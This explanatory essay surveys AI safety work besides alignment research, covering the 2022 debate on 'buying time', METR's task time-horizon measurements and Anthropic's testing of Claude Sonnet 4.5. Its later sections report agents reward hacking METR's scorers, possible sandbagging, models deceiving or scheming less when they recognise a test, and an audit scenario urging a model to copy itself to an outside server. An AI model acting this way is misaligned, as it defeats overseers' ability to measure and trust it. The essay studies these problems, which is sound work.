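# Evaluations, lab coordination, policy and outreach as ways to reduce AI risk, and their relation to alignment research

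## Four kinds of AI safety work besides alignment research

AI safety aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the chance that AI systems more capable than people escape human control and kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. They expect this danger to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

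Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. One researcher might look for a training method that doesn't reward a model for deceiving the people who rate its answers. Another might use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to find out what goal the model is pursuing. When such work succeeds, the engineers who train the models are the ones who have to act differently. They usually have a reason to, since a model that does what its developer wants is also a better product. But a safe method may require extra money, computing power or time, which researchers call the alignment tax, and a lab in a hurry may refuse to accept it.

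Four other kinds of work bear on the same risk, and each depends on different people changing what they do.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network when it tries. An alignment evaluation might check whether the model lies to its user when a lie would help it finish a task. Evaluations reduce risk indirectly, when somebody with authority over the model, usually the lab's leadership, responds to the results by delaying the release, tightening the safeguards or training the model again.

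Lab coordination helps frontier labs share safety information, adopt common standards or limit a race between them. Several companies have to act roughly together, because a lab that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't. The work consists of meetings between safety teams, draft standards, and agreements about what to publish and when to stop development.

Policy work is research, drafting, advice and advocacy meant to influence laws, regulators and international agreements. For it to work, legislators and officials have to act first, and then companies have to comply. Its advantage over voluntary coordination is that a law also binds labs whose leaders dismiss concerns about AI risk.

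Outreach is communication meant to change what people believe or do about AI risk. The audience might be lab researchers, ministers' advisers or voters. Outreach is the least direct of the four kinds of work because convincing people reduces risk only once they act.

### The case for buying time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety field debates its plans. They argued that the field had the wrong balance between alignment research and other ways to reduce AI risk. A few months earlier, they had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. Now they wanted many of those people to buy time by delaying the arrival of dangerous AI, so that safety work could catch up.

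They put numbers on it. Between 40% and 60% of alignment researchers should work on buying time, they wrote, against the roughly 20% who they thought were doing so. Among community-builders, the people who run the courses and groups that bring newcomers into the field, the share should rise from about 10% to between 20% and 40%. (Some comments quote other figures from the post, in which 80% of researchers work directly on alignment and 50% should. For researchers that comes to the same advice.)

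The argument depends on three premises that Larsen and colleagues stated openly: they expected AGI within 5 to 15 years, thought alignment was unlikely to come about by default, and thought the methods available then would probably fail. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy has much less reason to make sacrifices for a delay.

They thought delay would come mainly from the labs, because the date of AGI depends largely on how worried the labs' leaders and researchers are and on whether those people have feasible ways to act on that worry. A worried lab with a concrete plan would scale up its models more slowly, keep more of its discoveries to itself and make agreements that other labs could trust. As an example of how publishing helps competitors, they pointed to PaLM, a Google language model. Its developers had reported a 15% speed-up from running parts of the network in parallel, a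 technique every competitor could then use.

The work they had in mind included talks and private conversations with lab researchers, conferences across labs, and papers that test abstract worries with experiments, such as Lauro Langosco's demonstration that an AI agent can seem to learn one goal while learning another. It also included evaluations. Beth Barnes was then leading a project to build tests for dangerous models, in the hope that a lab would run such a test, dislike the result and hold the model back.

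They gave four reasons for preferring this to alignment research.

The simplest argument for working on something other than alignment research is the multiplier effect. Someone who delays AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work, whereas a year spent on alignment research adds only one person's work.

On comparative advantage, Larsen and colleagues believed that a few alignment researchers achieve vastly more than the rest, and guessed that the best might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. A median researcher who buys time gives those few longer to work. Larsen and colleagues also thought the ordinary researcher could do time-buying work well. A typical graduate of SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, could probably write a paper like Langosco's but probably couldn't invent a research agenda. People could find out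 which group they belonged to by trying to solve alignment for 6 to 12 months.

There are also side benefits, since a lab that takes the risk seriously will accept a higher alignment tax, move some of its own staff to safety and think harder before it deploys a model. This matters because labs may not use the safety methods they have. The three authors gave each item on one published list of safety measures only about a 20% chance of being used if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years.

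The remaining reason, end time, makes some delays far more valuable than others. Suppose progress continues as normal until a lab is about to deploy a model that could improve itself into something transformative. The lab finds in an evaluation that the model misbehaves, so it stops and warns its rivals. During the months that follow, the field has more researchers and a better understanding of the problem than ever before. Researchers can study the dangerous system's actual design instead of guessing at it. They can also use near-AGI systems as assistants, which Larsen and colleagues thought might make a year of alignment research 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. A pause also adds serial time, which matters because some research steps can't begin until others have finished, so hiring ten times as many people doesn't get the answer in a tenth of the time.

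A year gained early, say by persuading some capabilities researchers (those who make AI more powerful) to change careers, still gives a growing field another year to think. But researchers won't yet have the powerful assistants or be able to see the final design. If the people doing the persuading left alignment research to do it, the field also learns less in the meantime, as the authors conceded.

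Mau, a commenter who otherwise agreed with much of the post by Larsen and colleagues, thought the phrase "buying time" obscured the difference between gaining time now and gaining it in the final stretch before AGI. Slowing a careful lab today could use up the lead that would have let it stop safely near the end. Standards and regulations that restrain racing in the final stretch gain more valuable time, even if they do nothing to slow AI now. Mau seems right, which means that an intervention's effect on the date of AGI is a poor measure of its worth.

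### What one person's delay is worth

The multiplier argument can be written as a formula. Let *N* be the number of alignment researchers, *w* the average amount of work each does in a year, and *t* the years left before AGI. Total alignment work is then

*N* × *w* × *t*.

An average researcher who works on alignment for a year adds *w*. If she instead delays AGI by *d* years, she adds *N* × *w* × *d*, which equals *w* when *d* = 1/*N*.

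The usual guess in 2022 was that the world had about 300 alignment researchers. At that number, delaying AGI by one month adds 25 researcher-years, a twelfth of a year for each person. A person who works on buying time therefore seems to break even if she delays AGI by only 1/300 of a year, about 1.2 days, for every year she spends on it.

Wasil also published the post, under the name Akash (2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A commenter there called Linch questioned whether an ordinary person could delay AGI by 1.2 days. Perhaps 30,000 people were working to advance AI capabilities. If they all contribute equally, one person who cancels out the contribution of one capabilities worker slows progress by 1/30,000, which delays AGI by about seventeen and a half minutes over a year. Across 300 researchers,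 that delay adds a hundredth of a researcher-year, but the person gave up a whole researcher-year to achieve it. Linch concluded that she would have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at alignment research.

Emrik, another commenter on Akash's post, thought this was confused. He argued that people pushing capabilities reduce the chances of success for both kinds of work, so their number cancels out of the comparison and only the break-even figure of about 0.3% matters. He was right that the break-even figure doesn't depend on the 30,000. But as Linch replied, the amount of delay one person can cause may well depend on how many people are pushing the other way. If somebody invented an alignment method that any programmer could install for free, the labs would adopt it. But asking people to hold off from building AGI runs against their interests, and the effort it takes probably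 grows with the number of people who have a stake in carrying on.

So the disagreement is over the assumption that someone working to buy time offsets the work of one average worker. That assumption depends on several unstated ones, and changing them changes the answer a lot.

Alignment researchers may not all contribute equally. Max Clarke, also commenting on Akash, guessed that only about 30 people were really pushing the frontier of alignment and about 3,000 the frontier of capabilities. Suppose each of those 30 is worth 100 median researchers, the upper figure that Larsen and colleagues gave, and the other 270 are worth one each. The field's output then equals the work of 3,270 median researchers, so a median researcher who leaves takes away a much smaller share of it than if all 300 contributed equally. The table shows what such a person gains by cancelling one capabilities worker's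 share for a year. A value above 1 means this is better than doing alignment research.

| Alignment researchers | Capabilities workers, contributing equally | Gain, in years of a median researcher's work |
|---|---|---|
| 300, all equal | 30,000 | 0.01 |
| 30 worth 100 each, 270 worth 1 each | 30,000 | 0.11 |
| 30 worth 50 each, 270 worth 1 each | 3,000 | 0.59 |
| 30 worth 100 each, 270 worth 1 each | 3,000 | 1.09 |

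With the most favourable figures, the median researcher just about breaks even. One of the 30 should obviously stay where she is, as the post also recommended.

The next assumption, that capabilities workers contribute equally, is false. More importantly, they don't have equal influence over decisions. A few people decide whether a lab releases a model or publishes a result, so someone trying to buy time achieves far more by changing one such decision than by removing an average engineer. If a team of ten spends five years building an evaluation, it gives up 50 researcher-years. If the evaluation leads to a one-month delay at today's rate of progress in alignment, the team gains only 25, a net loss. If the month comes at the end, when AI assistants make research 5 to 10 times as productive, the team gains the equivalent of 125 to 250, so a 20% to 40% chance of success would be enough to break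 even.

That calculation overstates the team's effect because it counts a month's delay at one lab as a month's delay of AGI. If a rival is three weeks behind, delaying the lab by a month delays AGI by only three weeks. The formula also ignores that alignment work may compound. Emrik pointed out that an idea which makes every researcher slightly more efficient is worth more the earlier it spreads, which favours doing the research now. He added that much the same holds for outreach. He had called the multiplier argument perhaps the most important thing he had read on the forum, but later noted that he had become substantially less optimistic about buying time, though he still thought it a high priority to look into.

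The arithmetic shows that trying to offset the work of average capabilities workers one at a time is nearly hopeless, though it doesn't settle whether people should switch. It also shows that anyone arguing for buying time has to name a decision, the people who make it and a reason to think they will listen.

### Racing labs, careless rivals and clumsy persuaders

One objection is that the labs believe they are in a race and won't slow down. Larsen and colleagues answered that much of the racing is driven by fears that a competitor would use AGI badly or build one it couldn't control. If the labs shared roughly the same values and could see one another taking precautions, both fears would shrink, and well-run meetings between labs might help with that. They admitted that other interventions, such as slowing the leading lab, don't reduce racing at all and make sense only when the careful labs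 are well ahead. Their answer is reasonable but incomplete, because labs that trust one another's safety work may still race for customers.

A second worry is that persuasion may slow the careful labs, which are the most likely to respond to an argument about safety, and let a careless competitor take the lead. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the leading labs were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They preferred measures that slow everyone, such as a general reluctance to publish, and measures that could spread to other labs. If outside audits became normal, for example, good researchers might refuse to work for a lab that avoided them, and a regulator might require them.

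Their last reply was that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they would accept a lower chance that a careful lab builds AGI in exchange for a higher chance that a solution exists when somebody does. Suppose, for illustration, that the outcome is good only if a solution exists and the first lab to build AGI uses it. Suppose also that delay raises the chance of a solution by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance that the lab uses it from 80% to 60%. Delay then raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 16% to 18% for someone who initially gives a solution a 20% chance, but lowers it from 48% to 42% for someone who starts at 60%. So two people can agree about what a delay would do and still disagree about whether it is desirable, because one of them is more hopeful about alignment research. Larsen regarded this as the strongest argument against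 buying time.

The most heated debate was over the objection that clumsy efforts do harm. A chart in Akash's post compared the impact of alignment research and time-buying at different levels of talent, and Clarke, in a comment, thought the time-buying curve should dip well below zero at the low end. He argued that someone who fails at alignment research changes nothing, but someone who lectures machine-learning researchers and fails to persuade them may leave them unwilling to listen to anyone else. RobertM replied that alignment research can do harm too, because a good deal of progress in capabilities, including OpenAI's, had come from work that began as alignment research.

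Larsen and colleagues mostly agreed with their critics about the risk of clumsy outreach. They thought outreach to lab researchers needed people who knew the technical arguments, could understand a different point of view, had good judgment and had advisers who knew the field. They considered papers that ground the arguments in experiments safer, because these required little besides technical skill.

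A week later the three authors published a list of projects, *Ways to buy time* (2022), by Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (two of them under forum names), and it drew a long reply from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at one of the labs. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case to him for working on alignment. Two of them managed it without what he considered a clear flaw. A common failure was having no good answer to a simple question: OpenAI's InstructGPT seems to do what its users want when it can, so why wouldn't a bigger version go on doing so? Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could pass his test. Outreach on a large scale would therefore spread mostly bad arguments, and he thought the likely effect was negative even if those arguments frightened people in the right direction. (A related worry, which *Ways to buy time* quoted from the commenter Habryka, is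 that outreach distorts the arguments themselves.)

LawrenceC replied to Shah that it is valuable for people to have a general sense that AI risk is real, even if the average outreach attempt is slightly harmful. Shah didn't deny that value, but his main claim was that a few people could do this work well, not hundreds. He very much liked the rest of the list, such as setting safety standards and supporting the labs' safety teams, but he thought the way to do that work was to join a lab, where people know which standards are feasible and don't have to work around confidentiality rules.

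This is a serious problem for the 2022 recommendation in particular. Between 40% and 60% of 300 researchers is 120 to 180 people. *Ways to buy time* said that one or two very competent teams could probably run all the coordination events the field needed, while demonstrations of alignment failures could use five or more teams. So most of the 120 to 180 people would have worked on the experimental projects, which look a lot like alignment research.

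### Whether buying time is a kind of work

Several readers questioned the category more than the advice. One commenter on Larsen and colleagues estimated that close to half of the alignment community was already buying time under their definition, which included most safety staff at the labs and much of the work on demonstrating failures. If so, the recommended shift had already largely happened. The same commenter noted that the skills listed as suited to buying time, such as designing experiments and building on other people's ideas, were those of good empirical researchers, whom alignment research could hardly spare.

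TW123 objected to treating delay as the main benefit. Labs that coordinate, or that worry about safety, may adopt alignment methods they would otherwise have ignored and spend much more of their own money on the problem. That is valuable even if AGI arrives no later. TW123 also disagreed with seeing the problem as one that researchers solve once, given enough time, because there will always be more to do to make a system reliable.

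People who worked on governance complained that the field already existed. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Akash's post, said it read like AI governance and AI strategy "reinvented under a different name". He wanted people who understood both the technical problem and the strategic one, and feared an influx of people who understood neither. He added that anyone the post could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for the most ambitious time-buying work. Mau made a similar point more constructively, by naming things the post had missed. Antitrust law might forbid some agreements between labs, so somebody should work on changing the law or its enforcement. Companies can often agree on standards more easily through a standard-setting body. And if one leading lab ignored every appeal, a government might have to step in. Alignment researchers would not think of this work first, but it could decide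 whether a joint slowdown is legal.

Another commenter on Larsen and colleagues agreed that "buying time" wasn't a very useful category and sorted its contents by the type of work involved. The commenter put evaluations mostly under technical alignment research, as part of understanding models, reasoning that the best ones would use the same methods as other machine-learning research: fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar tasks, inventing new ways to prompt it, and applying interpretability. Whether this fits a test of pure capability is debatable. The commenter put lab coordination and policy work under governance, along with technical work that supports them, and thought people should do lab coordination mainly in close consultation with staff already at the big labs, who know the constraints and opportunities.

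Sorting the work into these four kinds is more useful to someone choosing a career than the label "buying time", because it shows what they would have to learn and whom they would work with. "Buying time" describes a hoped-for result, which people could pursue through work as different as fine-tuning a model and drafting a bill.

The last heading was outreach, such as handling logistics for a programme like the AGI Safety Fundamentals course or talking to machine-learning researchers directly. The commenter thought both seemed very different from buying time, or at least doubted that outreach to buy time differed much from outreach to recruit alignment researchers. This doubt is fair, since a conversation with an engineer might lead her to argue for a delay inside her lab or to leave and work on alignment, and the person who started it may have little control over which she does.

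## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

The evaluation project that Beth Barnes was leading in 2022 became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley with about 30 staff. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and the major AI companies give it computing credits but no cash. METR is best known for a chart that ranks AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

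The chart shows each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. When models succeed at these tasks, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

### From a task to a time horizon

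*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it ran about 30 times faster. A program can check the answer to every task, which makes scoring easy and consistent but leaves out work whose quality people would have to judge.

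METR then measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work quickly. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

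The people METR hires are skilled but new to the code they work on. When contractors worked on real issues from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. So a task METR rates at two hours is roughly what a new employee could do in that time.

To test an AI model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, shows it the results and prompts it for its next step. The model and the scaffold together make an agent. Staff then do elicitation, the work of bringing out the model's full ability. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. For example, a model that keeps writing its commands in the wrong format would look much weaker than it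 is. METR scores the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks, so staff can't tune the agent to the tasks that count.

The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, with a limit on time and on how much text it can process. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the day it would take in theory, because the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty.

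Each run either passes or fails. If a task has a numerical score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. Staff also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before METR settles their scores.

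To turn all these results into one number, METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, as tasks get longer. Let *h* be the model's 50% horizon, *t* the length of a task and *β* the slope of the curve. The chance of success *p* is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon, and *β* determines how much each doubling affects the predicted chance of success. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the model's passes and failures. It gives a task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones.

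Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so *x* is 1.2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. On a four-hour task, *x* is −1.2 and the success rate is about 23%. The model reaches 80% when *x* is about 1.39, which is 2.3 doublings below an hour, so its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

The curve also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. METR found that when OpenAI's GPT-5 was given tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

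### The results from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded values for the leading models up to February 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months. That is about seven and a half doublings, or one every four to five months. Growth was slower over the longer period that Kwa and colleagues studied, from 2019 to early 2025, when the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

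The estimate for any single model is much less certain than the trend. The confidence interval often runs from half the estimate to double it, and for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 it runs from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR researcher David Rein, quoted by Lee. Many of the errors affect every model alike. If the test suite happens to contain easy tasks, all the models look better, so the trend can be about right even if every estimate is too high.

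A model's time horizon can be much shorter when it has to succeed more reliably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. His objection is a good reason not to use the graph to forecast which jobs AI can take over, but it matters less for misuse, since a hacker whose agent fails half the time can often run it again.

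In May 2026 METR added a measurement of about 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so readers can infer little from this figure about how much further the model's abilities extend.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covered public models and the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgment. METR asked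 the models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why the original tasks stopped working

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of hard ones. In a review of its assumptions that March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move a leading model's estimated horizon by hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

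The choice of curve also affects the estimates. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it didn't fall to 50% until it reached much longer tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper.

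The human times are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

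Cheating makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, completing four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheating as failure, 57% if METR discards those runs and 70% if METR counts them as successes. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the three rates imply horizons of about 10, 22 and 43 hours. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a measure of useful work, but it can underestimate the agent's ability, because an agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly.

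Even a perfectly measured time horizon might mislead someone who treats every doubling as equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

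Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin called the tasks contrived and said the sample of human testers was small and biased. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of the time. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which labs train their models on anyway.

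OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a partial check on these measurements with data from inside a lab. It reports how often OpenAI's agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under METR's formula, those rates give a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points per month, but it puts the horizon on real work far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6. The horizon grew about as fast as on METR's chart.

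Naam is more sceptical about the growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Both can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easier ones. Either way, METR's number is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over.

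METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had already made 82 documented improvements. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Above those budgets, a person achieved more for the same money.

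### Which skills the work requires

Very little of this work requires a theory of alignment. Elicitation is ordinary machine-learning engineering, much like what a company does when it builds a product around a model. This kind of curve-fitting comes from the study of human test scores. The work also involves recruiting experts for hundreds of hours of labour and keeping the test software running. A good engineer can measure what a model can do without knowing how to make its goals safe, though the commenter who classed evaluations as technical alignment research was right that the two share many methods.

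That stops being true when METR has to show that a model lacks an ability. One success without cheating proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the scaffold was poor, the time limit was too short or the task was broken.

An agent may also fail through bad luck. If it succeeds at something dangerous one time in ten, the chance that it fails all of six attempts is about 53%. The chance that it fails every attempt drops below 5% only at 29 attempts. Even then, the result applies only to that agent with that scaffold, and someone else may get better performance from the same model a week later.

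In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) ask for similar caution in experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm. They recommend making experiments large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If an experiment finds no statistically significant effect, they recommend testing whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance, because a small study can miss a large effect.

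Larger samples don't help if the model is failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when METR evaluated GPT-5 before release, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

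So the test of capability depended on the company's cooperation and on the model's reasoning accurately reflecting what it was doing. Whether reasoning is accurate in this way is a question for alignment research, and it is harder to answer when a model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, list evaluations that still work on such models among the most urgent needs.

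### Whether anyone acts on the results

Larsen and colleagues hoped that bad test results would lead labs to hold models back. Kwa and colleagues note that many frontier labs have since committed to using measurements of specific abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic, for example, planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, describes how Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks checking its August 2026 statement that it hadn't reached that point.

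The public chart can't do much to stop a release, because METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public. An evaluation before release could stop one. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, but the findings were mostly reassuring and OpenAI released the model. The evaluation may still have been useful, since a worse result might have led to a different decision, but it isn't an example of a measurement delaying a release.

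The clearest use of METR's measurements in government is as evidence. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) presented an early update to the International AI Safety Report, which has the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. One finding they gave policymakers was that the best systems' 50% horizon had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for that report.

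METR's measurements have influenced what people propose. OpenAI now argues that the law should require labs to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and its own report sorts research tasks by hours of human work, much as METR does. There is less reason to think the measurements have changed policymakers' specific decisions. A report can cite them without any law following, and officials who do become worried may have been moved by using the products themselves.

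The chart has also reached people whom METR wasn't trying to warn. The Indian Express describes Wall Street investors studying it and AI companies competing for the highest score. It also reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. Most of that money would surely have been spent without METR, but if the chart persuaded investors to add even a little more, that counts against whatever time the measurements have gained.

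## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tests that look inside the model

Alignment evaluations are harder to interpret than METR's capability measurements, because evaluators want to know how the model will behave in real use but mostly have to observe it in scenarios they made up.

Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. It may notice that the scenario is implausible, or that the temptation in it is suspiciously convenient. Once a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

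Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in one it recognises as a test. An evaluator runs 100 scenarios. If the model recognises none of them, the chance of seeing no harmful act is about 0.003%, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the model is safe. If it recognises 80, only the other 20 can reveal the harmful behaviour, and the chance of a clean result rises to 12%. If it recognises 95, the chance is 59%.

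The evaluator could discard every scenario in which the model mentions a test and count the rest, but this works only if the model mentions every test it recognises. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* compared relying on this to expecting a student to tell the exam supervisor that she is cheating. The comparison assumes that the model has a motive to keep quiet, but the model could equally fail to mention the test because nothing prompted it to.

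Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to tell whether a safety method works. *Deliberative alignment* trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts, and it substantially reduces scheming in tests. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, part of that improvement comes from models recognising the tests.

### How often the model voiced suspicion

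Anthropic encountered the problem on a large scale when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system card is a lab's published report on a new model's abilities and risks, and the *System Card* (2025) for this model has a long chapter on alignment.

Much of the evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that simulates a user or a whole workplace and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Researchers gave it about 400 short scenario descriptions. In one, the auditor had to use a discussion of ethics to lead the model to conclude that it should copy itself to an outside server. The auditor ran more than 600 investigations, half of them with at least 60 messages, and another copy of Opus 4.1 graded the results. On the main measure of misaligned behaviour, Sonnet 4.5's score was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4, the best earlier model.

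In about 13% of the transcripts, however, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because the situation looked like a test or a trick. In one conversation it pointed out that the user had reversed his political opinions three times in a row, which isn't how people change their minds. Its reasons weren't always good. It found another scenario suspicious partly because the model had permission to edit configuration files, which is fairly common in real use.

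Two outside organisations also found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 did so 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The percentages depend heavily on the scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models on the same test.

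AISI also asked the models directly whether a scenario was an evaluation or real use. Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors, so it had probably not become much better at spotting tests. Instead, the idea of a test had become more prominent in how it handled a scenario.

Apollo found no strategic deception by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tasks where comparison models deceived up to 12% of the time. But in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning mentioned a test, and Apollo couldn't rule out that this partly explained the result.

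Anthropic tried to make its scenarios more believable by having another copy of Opus 4.1 reject the auditor's least plausible messages. Evaluation awareness fell by about 25%, and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%. The small rise is mildly reassuring, though the filter removed only the most obvious clues. Anthropic didn't fully understand what caused the evaluation awareness, but thought one cause was its own safety training, which had come to cover more of the kinds of behaviour being tested.

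### What researchers found inside it

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are very hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite them as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

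Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 and compared an early version of the model with the final one. The features that had grown much stronger on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct included four labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On one set of 100 such scenarios, called synthetic honeypots, the "fake or suspicious content" feature had grown the most. The researchers measured activations on the honeypots before the model had written anything, so the activations didn't just reflect its own remarks about tests. The four features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

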